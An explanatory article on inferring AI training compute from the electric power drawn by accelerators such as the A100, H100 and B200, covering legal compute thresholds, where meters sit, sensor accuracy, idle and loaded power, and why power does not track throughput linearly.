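# Estimating AI compute from electric power: what the power draw of accelerators shows, and why it does not scale linearly with performance

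## Why would anyone estimate AI compute from electric power?

Estimating AI compute from electric power means inferring how many calculations a computer did from how much electricity it used. AI models run on specialised chips that draw far more power when working than when idle, and each calculation uses a small amount of energy. Someone who can read the electricity meter therefore has some evidence of how many calculations were done, even without access to the machine's software. Most of the interest comes from AI governance. Several laws now place duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of calculations to train, and someone other than the developer may eventually want to check how many a model took.

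### Operations, watts and joules

An operation is one addition or multiplication by a chip. An operation on numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Compute is the total number of operations over some period, and throughput is the number per second, so compute relates to throughput as distance does to speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because 1 TFLOP/s is a throughput of a trillion (10^12) operations per second, while 10^26 FLOP is an amount of compute.

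Power is a rate, measured in watts, and energy is a total, measured in joules; one watt sustained for one second is one joule. A power reading is therefore evidence about a chip's throughput at that moment, and the energy the chip used over a month is evidence about its compute for that month. A single operation uses very little energy, so engineers measure it in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

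Accelerators are chips that do the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A node is one server, which usually holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. A meter on the node's power cable measures the combined power draw of all these parts.

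Utilisation is the number of operations a chip performed divided by the number it could have performed in the same time at its published peak rate. NVIDIA's driver software also reports a percentage called "GPU utilisation", but that figure, better called a "busy counter", only shows the share of the time that any program was running on the chip. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and still do little arithmetic, for instance because it is mostly waiting for data.

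Developers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, the computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the model learns from a large body of data. In inference, people use the finished model. A language model handles a request in two phases. During the prompt phase, or prefill, the chip processes the whole input in parallel. During the token phase, or decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before. The prompt phase requires a lot of arithmetic, while the token phase is mostly limited by how fast data arrive from memory.

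### Why the law counts operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the US government on models whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the order also required owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough networking, to report their existence and location. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days to reach 10^26. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so neither requirement is in force.

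The compute threshold remained after the order ended because three US states put it into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and they place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, only California's threshold is in force. Congress could still override all three laws. A draft federal bill published in June 2026 would preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

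The European Union set a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*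 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives several reasons to count training operations as a proxy. Training compute correlates with capability. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and it tracks cost, so the regulatory burden falls on companies with money. Outsiders, such as the company that owns the chips, could also check it without seeing trade secrets. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by computing longer when they answer, and partly because developers train on data generated by other models. They still think compute is the best measure available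 before a model's release, and they would use it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models rather than to mark a fixed level of ability.

The compute that counts under the law differs somewhat from the compute the chips perform. California's figure includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Developers need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments or the recomputation of activations, a common way to save memory by calculating intermediate results a second time. All of these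 use electricity, so an estimate based on power would tend to exceed the legal figure even if it gave a perfect count of the cluster's operations.

The Commission also wants every operation to count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. This is simple for lawyers, but it makes compute harder to estimate from power, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers uses much less energy than multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

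### Compute accounting

*Governing Through the Cloud*, written by Heim and colleagues in March 2024, when the executive order was still in force, argued that cloud companies, which rent out accelerators by the hour, could help governments enforce such thresholds. One task it proposed is "compute accounting", estimating how much compute a customer has used on a given cluster. A related task, workload classification, is to determine what kind of job the customer ran. Compute accounting is useful even when the kind of job is unknown, because no single job can have used more compute than the customer's total.

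They describe two ways of doing it. The theoretical method needs only billing records and a data sheet:

compute = number of chips × peak throughput × time × utilisation

The Commission's guidelines give developers the same formula. In their worked example, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 10^23 operations. Developers can also estimate compute from the model's design. For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of training data, so a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Outsiders cannot use this method, since a cloud company, for example, usually does not know the number of parameters or tokens.

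Suppose a regulator wants to know how many H100s a customer would need to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. NVIDIA's data sheet lists a peak of about 989 TFLOP/s per chip for 16-bit numbers. This "dense" figure excludes a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros. At 34% utilisation, each chip performs about 3.36 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.61 × 10^21 over 90 days (7.78 million seconds). The customer would therefore need about 38,000 chips to reach 10^26.

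Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000 chips in a footnote that uses the same 90 days and 34% utilisation but doesn't show the calculation. Getting 60,000 requires a peak of about 630 TFLOP/s or a utilisation nearer 22%. It is unclear where the difference comes from. Their argument still holds, since very few customers can rent either number of chips, but anyone who uses the footnote as a rule of thumb will overestimate the number of chips by more than half.

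Utilisation is the least certain term in the formula. The invoice shows the chips and the hours, and the maker publishes the peak, but the 34% is a guess about how much of that peak the chips achieved. The customer would need 26,000 chips at 50% utilisation, the Commission's assumption for its image generator, and 65,000 at 20%. The peak is also less certain than it seems, because it depends on the number format. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

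The empirical method replaces the guess with measurements. Accelerators contain performance counters, small circuits that tally events such as executed instructions. A provider with the right software can read these counters and add them up across the cluster. It can also measure how fast data move in and out of a chip's memory, and roughly estimate the arithmetic from that if it knows about how many operations the job performs on each piece of data. Network traffic between nodes shows which machines are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues want providers to track throughput as well as totals, because a customer could train a model in stages at several cloud companies and stay under the threshold at each.

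Electric power is the fallback for estimating AI compute when nobody can observe the chip's utilisation precisely. Heim and colleagues, who give it one short paragraph, note that a node, or even a single accelerator, draws considerably more power when it runs a job than when it idles. They also say that power "does not simply scale linearly with performance", citing measurements that Patel and colleagues published in 2023, and that calibrating for the specific device may improve the estimate. They add that power reflects data movement as well as arithmetic, since both use energy. This makes power a broad indicator, but it also means that some of the measured energy was not used for operations.

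The paragraph contains no numbers and no indication of how accurate a calibrated device's estimates would be or how often it would need calibrating. In an appendix, they rate power draw as already available to some providers and as hard for a customer to disguise without losing substantial efficiency. That seems a plausible deterrent for a customer with a limited budget, but it is less reassuring if the customer is a government that badly wants to hide something.

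### Who would need a power meter

The method can be useful even to cloud companies, which own the chips but cannot always read the counters easily. Many large customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which the customer controls all the software and the provider controls little beyond the network and the building. Heim and colleagues rate counters as difficult to collect on these servers. Detailed counters also raise confidentiality questions, and a provider would have to cover their collection in its terms of service. Power consumption is less of a problem, since providers already log it to keep their machines healthy.

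Regulators cannot always get an independent account of a developer's compute, because some of the biggest AI developers run their own data centres and would be reporting their own use. Heim and colleagues suggest that whistleblower schemes or direct inspections may be necessary in such cases. An inspector could check the developer's declared compute against electricity records.

The hardest case is a treaty inspection, where the inspected party may be trying to cheat. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a hypothetical international agreement to limit computation, under which an outside auditor checks whether a country or company complies. Utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and memory statistics all come from silicon that the inspected party controls, so the auditor could not trust them without tamper-resistant hardware and firmware that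 do not yet exist. A meter on the power feed is physically separate from the chips. The auditor could install it in an existing data centre, guard it, and read it without relying on the operator's software.

A method could easily be good enough for the cloud company but useless for the treaty inspector. If the cloud company's customer is honest, an estimate that is reasonably accurate on average is enough, because errors in either direction are probably not the result of deception. The inspector needs to know the most computing that could lie behind a given power reading when someone has arranged the work to keep the reading low.

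### From joules to operations

Stripped down, the power method is a division:

compute = energy ÷ energy per operation

A meter supplies the energy, with some error of its own. The trouble is in the divisor.

If each of the 38,000 H100s drew its rated 700 watts for the whole 90 days, which real chips may not do, together they would draw about 27 megawatts and use 58 gigawatt-hours, or 2.1 × 10^14 joules, excluding the rest of the server. Spread over 10^26 operations, that is about 2.1 pJ per operation. An inspector who knew that figure could start from the 58 gigawatt-hours and recover the 10^26. But the 2.1 pJ depends on the assumption of 34% utilisation, so the calculation would only reproduce that assumption. To estimate compute from a meter reading, the inspector needs an independent figure for energy per operation, which calibration is meant to provide.

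The estimate is sensitive to the energy used per operation. If each operation took 1.4 pJ, the same electricity was enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If each took 3 pJ, it was enough for only 0.7 × 10^26, which puts the model below the threshold. For comparison, the Commission lets developers report their training compute to within 30%, even though they have the counters, the code and the training logs.

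Kimpson and colleagues write the relation out more fully. In their model a device's power is the throughput multiplied by the energy each extra operation costs, plus an overhead for everything else: leakage current, idle circuits, cooling. Over a period, this gives

compute = (energy − overhead energy) ÷ marginal energy per operation

The marginal figure excludes the overhead, whereas the 2.1 pJ above is an average that includes it. The two are easy to confuse, and they can differ greatly on a lightly loaded machine, where the overhead is divided among only a few operations.

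Neither figure is a fixed property of the chip. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where those values are stored in the machine, and the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these, but someone metering the power from outside can't see them. For an old generation of chips, Kimpson and colleagues cite component-level figures from 0.03 to 100 pJ for arithmetic and on-chip memory access. The average over a whole job should vary a good deal less, since every job mixes low-energy and high-energy steps, but the range gives an idea of how much the energy per operation can vary.

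European law already allows the reverse conversion, from compute to energy. Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act require developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy the model consumed. If they don't know, they may base the figure on the computational resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024) gives the same interpretation. A developer who starts from a count of operations has to multiply it by the energy per operation, which is the number the inspector lacks. The Commission is still working out how to measure AI's energy use, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation on the question. Until the Commission settles on a method, a regulator should be careful about using these documents to check a developer's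 declared compute, because an energy figure calculated from that compute will agree with it whether or not either is right.

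## What does a power meter read when an accelerator is idle and when it is working?

The energy figure an inspector uses to estimate operations depends on where the meter is. A sensor on the accelerator's circuit board leaves out the rest of the server, while a meter on the rack also includes the processors and fans. Either way, the difference between idle and working power is large. An H100 draws roughly 70 watts when idle and close to 700 in a stress test.

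### Where the meter goes

Most published power figures come from a sensor on the accelerator's board. Recent NVIDIA GPUs measure current with shunt resistors, which have a very low, known resistance. Current passing through the resistor produces a small voltage, which the board uses to calculate the current and then the power. Software reads the result through NVML, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes as a library for monitoring and managing GPUs. The command-line tool nvidia-smi uses NVML. DCGM, a monitoring tool for data-centre GPUs, also reports power.

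The reading covers the whole board, including the memory. It also includes the chip's links to other GPUs and to the host computer, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Question about nvmlDeviceGetPowerUsage and gpu power consumption*. It excludes the server's processors, fans and power supplies. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source external sensor, reports that the reading updates about ten times a second. NVIDIA offers no consistent breakdown of the total into arithmetic, memory and communication, according to *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026).

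A researcher who doesn't want to rely on that sensor can put another one on the cables that feed the card. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, did this with a small commercial meter. A plug-in card takes most of its power through 12-volt cables and up to 75 watts through its slot on the motherboard, so they also needed an adapter to route the slot's power through the meter. The setup took 5,000 readings a second and measured everything except the slot's 3.3-volt supply, which provides at most 10 watts. It is a laboratory method, since they had to mount each card in a test PC.

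One level further out, the server's management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard, reports the whole server's power through an interface called IPMI. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, read this total once a second on a server with two GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. The total included processors, memory, fans and power-supply losses. The controller's readings of processor power agreed with Intel's counters to within 0.6%, but Luo and colleagues had no external meter to check the total against.

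The rack's power distribution unit is in effect a heavy-duty socket strip that can meter the electricity it supplies. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) took readings from one every minute. A rack meter leaves out the building's transformers and central cooling plant, and what it includes can depend on the wiring. In their rack, a water-cooled door removed the server's heat, but the server's readings did not include the door's electricity because it came from a different distribution unit.

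Power readings taken a minute apart cannot show how quickly a GPU's power draw rises and falls during training. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) recorded GPU power every 100 milliseconds and found that it fell at the end of each training step, when the GPUs stop to synchronise. For one language model, it repeatedly fell from the rated maximum to about 20% of it, with only seconds between drops. Missing these drops matters little when measuring a month's energy use, provided the meter adds up the energy between readings rather than taking snapshots.

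Who controls the reading also depends on where the power is measured. Cloud companies often give a customer's virtual machine direct access to the GPU, so the customer runs the driver and the provider cannot use it. The provider can still query the GPU through the management controller, but Patel and colleagues describe this route as slow and unreliable. Readings from the power distribution units reach the provider within about two seconds and require nothing from the customer.

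Kimpson and colleagues note that a treaty inspector's own meter on the power feed would also measure conversion losses and cooling power that the board's sensor omits. The inspector then has to allow for a wider range of power that isn't used for arithmetic.

### How accurate is the sensor on the chip?

NVIDIA's documentation is unclear about how accurate its power readings are. The nvidia-smi manual gave an accuracy of plus or minus 5 watts when Yang and colleagues consulted it. Kimpson and colleagues found that the NVML documentation gives plus or minus 5%, but only for the Fermi and Kepler generations, which date from the early 2010s. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, which keeps a running total of joules.

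Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations, using a program that switched each GPU between rest and heavy arithmetic at an adjustable rate. They had physical access to about 20 of the cards, and on those they could compare the sensor with the external meter. At steady power the two sets of readings lay almost exactly on a straight line, but its slope was slightly off, so the error was roughly a percentage of the reading rather than a fixed number of watts. On most cards it was within 5%, which would be up to 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. The size and direction of the error differed even between cards of the same model, probably because of manufacturing tolerances in the resistors.

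This kind of error has little effect on compute accounting if the same sensor supplies both the calibration and the later readings, because a card that reads 3% high will do so both times. It matters more when someone calibrates one card and applies the result to another. Across thousands of chips the errors may largely cancel, although Yang and colleagues caution that they might not.

Timing can cause much larger errors. The A100's sensor gives a new value every 100 milliseconds, but each value is an average over only 25 of them, so the reading misses the power drawn during the other 75. Yang and colleagues found this by running their on-off program slightly out of step with the sensor and searching for the averaging window that best reproduced the reported values. The H100's "instant" reading has the same 25-millisecond window, while its default reading is an average over the past second.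 The GH200, which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with a processor, had a window of only 20 milliseconds in every 100, and its "instant" GPU reading also included the processor's power.

The effect can be large for short jobs. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program repeatedly on an A100, nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts. When the load repeated every 100 milliseconds, in time with the sensor, the sensor kept sampling the same part of the cycle, and the energy error had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They also ran nine ordinary benchmarks once each, and the uncorrected sensor readings had an average energy error of 39%. Repeating each program for several seconds, adding short delays and discarding the start-up period reduced the error to about 5%.

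A training run lasts for weeks, so the sampling window should eventually fall on every part of the cycle, and the long-run average should be about as accurate as the steady readings. That would not hold if the job's cycle stayed synchronized with the sensor's, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. The energy counter may avoid the problem, but NVIDIA does not document whether it has the same gaps. Kimpson and colleagues used the counter on A100s and still allowed for a 5% error.

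### "Idle" is a range

An idle accelerator's power draw depends on its state. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 in five idle states: before any program had opened the GPU, with a program loaded, with the program's data in memory too, immediately after heavy work, and after a minute of cooling down. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, from the cold card. The highest was 96.2 watts, just after the heavy work, and the draw fell to 76.5 watts over the next few readings. With a program and its data loaded, the card never drew less than 73.4 watts.

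Floor power is the power a device draws regardless of the arithmetic it does. On this card, floor power changed by 33 watts, about 8% of the chip's 400-watt rating, while the chip performed no useful operations.

Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, traced much of the variation to the chip's clock speed. When a program first uses an NVIDIA GPU, the driver creates a "context", the set of resources the program needs to run there. The driver also raises the clock speed to its maximum and keeps it there even if the program does nothing. This increased the idle draw of an H100 from 72 to 122 watts, of a plug-in A100 from 54 to 80 watts, and of a B200, a Blackwell chip, from 182 to 234 watts.

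The amount of data in memory made almost no difference to idle power. Vadari filled up to 72 gigabytes and saw the power change by less than a watt, as expected, because this type of memory constantly refreshes all its cells whether or not they hold useful data. An H100 holding a language model with 7 billion parameters drew 121.5 watts, the same as one holding a similar amount of empty data. An idle reading can therefore be evidence that a program is loaded, but not of the model's size.

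Since late 2025, NVIDIA's driver has also had a setting that prevents this rise in clock speed, and it removed nearly all of the extra draw on the H100 and A100. An operator can therefore lower an H100's idle draw by about 50 watts with one line of configuration, and someone with only a power meter could easily mistake the drop for a change in workload.

Chips spend a lot of time in this loaded but inactive state. Lei and colleagues followed 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days and looked for stretches of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the chip's arithmetic, memory and communication were all nearly inactive. These stretches made up 19.7% of the time for which programs were loaded and 10.7% of the energy. During one such stretch, an L40S (a smaller data-centre GPU) drew about 110 watts, compared with 35 watts once the program had ended. An estimate that converted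 all of that energy into operations would overstate how much computation the jobs did.

Idle readings for the same model of chip agree fairly well between sites. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100 at a US national laboratory, within a watt of Vadari's figure. Vadari also had 18 days of records from 14 H100s in production, where idle chips averaged 75 watts with no program loaded and 146 watts with one. The 146 watts is well above the 122 watts in the controlled test, and the two servers differed by about 23 watts per GPU. A figure from another laboratory for an idle chip with a program loaded could therefore be off by 20 watts or more.

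### Readings under load

Latif and colleagues metered a complete server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It had eight H100s, AMD processors and 1.5 terabytes of system memory, and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts. It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle. While training ResNet, an image classifier, it drew a median of 4.68 kilowatts with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kilowatts with batches of 4,096. The run with the smaller batches used four times as much energy in total because it took much longer. While training a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts.

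In a stress test meant to find the upper limit, all eight GPUs multiplied matrices continuously and the server drew 7.97 kilowatts, barely more than with Llama. Adding a stress test of the processors and memory brought the median to 8.43 kilowatts and the highest reading to 8.48 kilowatts, still about 17% below the server's rating.

Most of the 1.86 kilowatts at idle went to processors, memory, fans and losses rather than the accelerators. Eight H100s at 72 watts each would account for only about 0.6 kilowatts, or 0.98 if each had a program loaded. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different machines, but it suggests that someone metering a server has to subtract an idle draw that depends at least as much on the server's design as on its accelerators.

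A single server may also not be typical of large training runs, in which thousands of chips exchange data. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) therefore adds measurements from multi-server training to the Brookhaven data. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers with four H100s each, the GPUs and processors together drew between about 12 and 48 kilowatts at different points in the job. An inspector who took one reading at a random moment could misjudge the power by a factor of four, and converting power into operations could add more error.

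Blackwell chips draw more power both when idle and when working. A B200 with no program loaded draws two and a half times as much as an H100 in the same state. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared the B200 with the newer B300 on a range of jobs. Both chips reached 95–97% of their rated power on a large vision transformer, a type of image model. On older convolutional image models, the B300 drew only 36–53% of its 1,100 watts, although it was working throughout and the test had removed data-loading delays. Luo and colleagues used a server with two RTX PRO 6000 cards, which are also Blackwell. Together, the cards drew about 800 watts while a language model was generating text and about 150 watts while the model waited for other software to finish.

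| Hardware | Idle | Under load | Rated | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB (SXM) | 63–96 W | – | 400 W | Kimpson and colleagues |
| H100 | 72 W; 122 W with a program loaded | 696 W (stress test) | 700 W | Vadari (idle); Vercellino and colleagues (load) |
| B200 | 182 W; 234 W with a program loaded | 950–970 W (vision transformer) | 1,000 W | Vadari (idle); Zand and colleagues (load) |
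| B300 | – | about 400–580 W (convolutional models); 1,045–1,070 W (vision transformer) | 1,100 W | Zand and colleagues |
| Two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | about 150 W with a program loaded | about 800 W | 1,200 W | Luo and colleagues |
| Server with eight H100s | 1.86 kW | 7.92 kW (Llama); 8.43 kW (stress test) | 10.2 kW | Latif and colleagues |

Someone with only a reading for the whole server also has to estimate the accelerators' share. Patel and colleagues found that GPUs account for about half of the power an operator must reserve for a server with eight A100s, but about 60% of the power that servers in a production cluster actually drew. In Luo and colleagues' two-GPU server, the GPUs' share was between 55% and 59%. While the model was generating code, the CPUs took another 24%, and most of the remainder went to fans and conversion losses. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet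 Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) reports that about 27% of node power on a cluster called Alex went to parts other than the GPUs and CPUs, including 6% to fans.

The eight H100s in the Brookhaven server would draw 5.6 kilowatts at their full 700 watts each, which is 55% of the server's rated power but 70% of what it drew in the GPU stress test. At idle, the GPUs' share of the server's draw was perhaps a third. This share depends on the machine and rises with the load, so no single percentage converts a server reading into an accelerator reading.

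### What a reading above idle shows

A power reading well above idle is good evidence that a chip is working. An H100 may draw 120 watts only because a program is loaded, but a loaded program that does nothing cannot account for 400 watts. Power readings can therefore expose an operator's false claim that a cluster went unused all month.

The amount of arithmetic is much harder to infer from power draw. Luo and colleagues ran the same 27-billion-parameter model in two ways. When it solved mathematics problems one at a time, it produced about 48 tokens per second and the two GPUs together drew about 840 watts. When it served many users at once, it produced 1,494 tokens per second and the GPUs drew 802 watts. Each token takes roughly the same arithmetic, so the GPUs did about thirty times as much arithmetic per second when serving many users, while drawing slightly less power.

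The busy counter would not have helped, because on the same server it was close to 100% whenever the model was generating code for a single user, which is also slow, one-at-a-time work. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so 48 tokens per second takes around 2.6 trillion operations per second, or 1.3 trillion per chip. Even the older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so the counter can show nearly 100% when a chip's utilisation is below 1%.

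A modern GPU contains dozens or hundreds of processing units that work in parallel, and the whole chip counts as busy even if a program occupies only one of them. Power draw better reflects how many units are in use. When Yang and colleagues ran their test program on 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of an RTX 3090's processing units, the power rose at every step. The busy counter would, by definition, have read 100% in all six cases.

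In Latif and colleagues' tests, the busy counter rose with power across the runs, averaging 36% for small-batch ResNet, 77% for large-batch ResNet and 93% for Llama. This is probably because the GPUs in the ResNet runs often had nothing to run, and the counter registers such gaps. Latif and colleagues take the 93% as a sign that the chips were near saturation. The power reading partly supports this, since Llama drew almost as much as the stress test, but neither measurement shows how close the chips came to their peak arithmetic rate. A run with a 93% busy counter could easily have the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed.

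DCGM offers finer counters, such as the share of time that the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are active. Lei and colleagues used these counters to identify inactive periods, though some GPU models lack some of them.

### Why rated power is a poor substitute

People without a meter often use rated power instead, also called thermal design power or TDP. This is the maker's design figure for how much a chip or server draws in sustained use, and engineers need it to plan wiring and cooling. Academic researchers commonly multiply it by the reported training hours to estimate a model's energy use. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton objects that the figure is a maximum that real workloads rarely reach. He suggests 75% of rated power as a rule of thumb, based on a talk by Newkirk, one of Latif's co-authors, but warns that the range is wide.

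Power draw varies widely as a share of rated power. The Brookhaven server drew 46% of its rated power in the small-batch ResNet run, 78% for Llama and 83% in the heaviest stress test. The 756 GPUs that Lei and colleagues followed used 41.6% of the energy they would have used running constantly at rated power, partly because they were often idle. The B300's readings ranged from 36% to 97%, depending on the model.

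A single chip under a stress test can draw close to its rated power. Vercellino and colleagues measured 696 watts on H100s rated at 700. Chips can also exceed their rating, as Patel and colleagues saw A100s do at the start of requests to a language model, in spikes that usually lasted less than a second. In their production cluster, the combined peak of the eight GPUs in a server went as much as 500 watts over their total rating of 3,200 watts.

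Multiplying rated power by hours only restates the chip-hours on the invoice in different units, so it cannot show whether the chips were working. It can also distort an estimate made from a real meter reading. The earlier example of 38,000 H100s used rated power to get 58 gigawatt-hours for 10^26 operations, or 2.1 pJ per operation. If the chips actually drew 75% of their rating, the meter would show about 43 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who divided that by 2.1 pJ would get 0.75 × 10^26 operations, a quarter below the 10^26 threshold that the model had in fact reached.

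## Why does power not rise in proportion to computing speed?

An accelerator's power does not rise in proportion to its computing speed, for three reasons. It draws some power regardless of the work, a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and a faster clock doesn't speed up some jobs because the chip is waiting for data from memory. An accelerator doing half the arithmetic therefore doesn't draw half the power, and an inspector can't convert watts into operations with a single number.

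### The power equation

Nearly all modern chips use a technology called CMOS, in which billions of tiny switches, the transistors, charge and discharge the circuits connected to them. Each circuit acts as a small capacitor, and the chip uses energy every time it charges one. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard equation for a chip's power:

P = αCV²f + P_static

A chip's power in watts is P = αCV²f. C is the capacitance of all the chip's logic, a measure of how much charge it holds per volt, and the activity factor α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a given clock cycle. V is the supply voltage, which is close to 1 volt on modern accelerators, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. The chip uses αCV² of energy in one cycle, so multiplying by f gives watts. The voltage is squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each circuit and also uses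 more energy per unit of charge.

Engineers call αCV²f the dynamic power. A chip also draws static power, P_static, even when nothing switches. Much of it comes from leakage, the small current that passes through transistors that are nominally off.

The equation contains the clock frequency, but an inspector wants the throughput. Suppose the chip completes N operations per cycle. Its throughput F is then N × f, and replacing f with F/N gives the floor-plus-slope model:

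P = rF + P₀, where r = αCV²/N

Here r is the marginal energy per operation, and P₀ is the floor power, which includes static power. The clock frequency does not appear in r because, at a fixed voltage, doubling the clock doubles the dynamic power but halves the time the work takes, so each operation uses the same energy.

A graph of power against throughput would be a straight line starting at P₀ if r and P₀ were constants, but in practice both vary.

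### Floor power

Suppose a hypothetical accelerator draws 80 watts while waiting for work and another 320 watts of dynamic power when running at full clock and voltage, for a total of 400 watts. If it runs at full speed half the time, it averages 240 watts, which is 60% of full power for 50% of the work. If it runs at full speed a tenth of the time, it averages 112 watts, which is 28% of full power for 10% of the work.

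Computer scientists call hardware energy-proportional if its power closely tracks its utilisation. Lei and colleagues note that most of the classic research on this concerned servers and ordinary processors. In *Energy Calculus*, Chowdhury, Chung and colleagues (2026) write that GPUs are not power-proportional, because static power keeps their minimum draw high. In one example, two A100s process one layer of a small language model in 4.32 milliseconds, using 3.32 joules. Each card draws 60 watts of static power, so together they use 0.52 joules on it, about 16% of the total. The chips were busy throughout, and static power's share would be larger on lightly used chips.

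Power does not rise in proportion to computing speed partly because a GPU draws some power regardless of its clock speed. In *Optimizing performance-per-watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing*, Price, Clark and colleagues (2014) ran a radio-astronomy program on an older GPU, the NVIDIA K20, using water cooling to control its temperature. At the default voltage setting, each extra megahertz added about 0.14 watts, or about 99 watts at the default clock of 705 MHz. The card drew about 150 watts in total at 30°C, so roughly 50 watts did not depend on the clock. Each extra operation took about 48 pJ, while the average operation took 74 pJ, including its share of that fixed power.

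Researchers don't agree on how to measure the floor. *EnergAIzer* (2026), which describes a tool for estimating GPU power, adds leakage to the circuit board's constant draw and treats the total as idle power, which can be measured directly. *Wattchmen* (2026), which describes another such tool, distinguishes the constant power a GPU draws in its lowest power state from the static power its shared parts draw once it is active. If that is right, an idle reading understates the floor of a working chip. Vadari's measurements are consistent with this, since merely loading a program added 50 watts to an H100's draw.

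Leakage also rises with temperature. In physical models of transistors, it grows roughly as T²e^(−b/T), where T is the absolute temperature and b is a positive constant, so each extra degree adds more than the last. When Price and colleagues let the K20 warm from 30°C to 90°C at the same clock, its efficiency fell from 13.5 to 12.4 billion operations per joule. Its speed did not change, so its power must have risen by about 9%. Someone estimating compute from the power draw of a card like this could therefore mistake a cooling fault for extra computing.

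Lowering the voltage reduces leakage as well as dynamic power. *Run-Time Power Modelling in Embedded GPUs with Dynamic Voltage and Frequency Scaling* (2020), a study of small GPUs, found that its estimates of static power improved when it scaled them with the square of the voltage. The figures for the invented device leave out this effect and keep its floor at 80 watts at every voltage.

### Why a faster clock needs a higher voltage

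Every circuit in a chip has to finish switching before the next clock tick. Circuits switch faster at a higher voltage, so raising the clock speed usually requires raising the voltage too. Price and colleagues tested this limit by running the K20 at a low 900 millivolts. The chip froze at 1,005 MHz. At 955 MHz it ran the program, but the results were wrong whenever the chip was hotter than 70°C.

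Dynamic power is proportional to V² × f, so if voltage rose in exact proportion to the clock, dynamic power would grow with the cube of the speed. Halving the clock would then cut dynamic power to an eighth. Real chips save less than that because their voltage varies less than their clock. On the K20, NVIDIA's 758 MHz preset is 23% faster than its 614 MHz preset, but its voltage is only 10–11% higher. By the equation, its dynamic power is about 50% higher, compared with 88% under a cube law.

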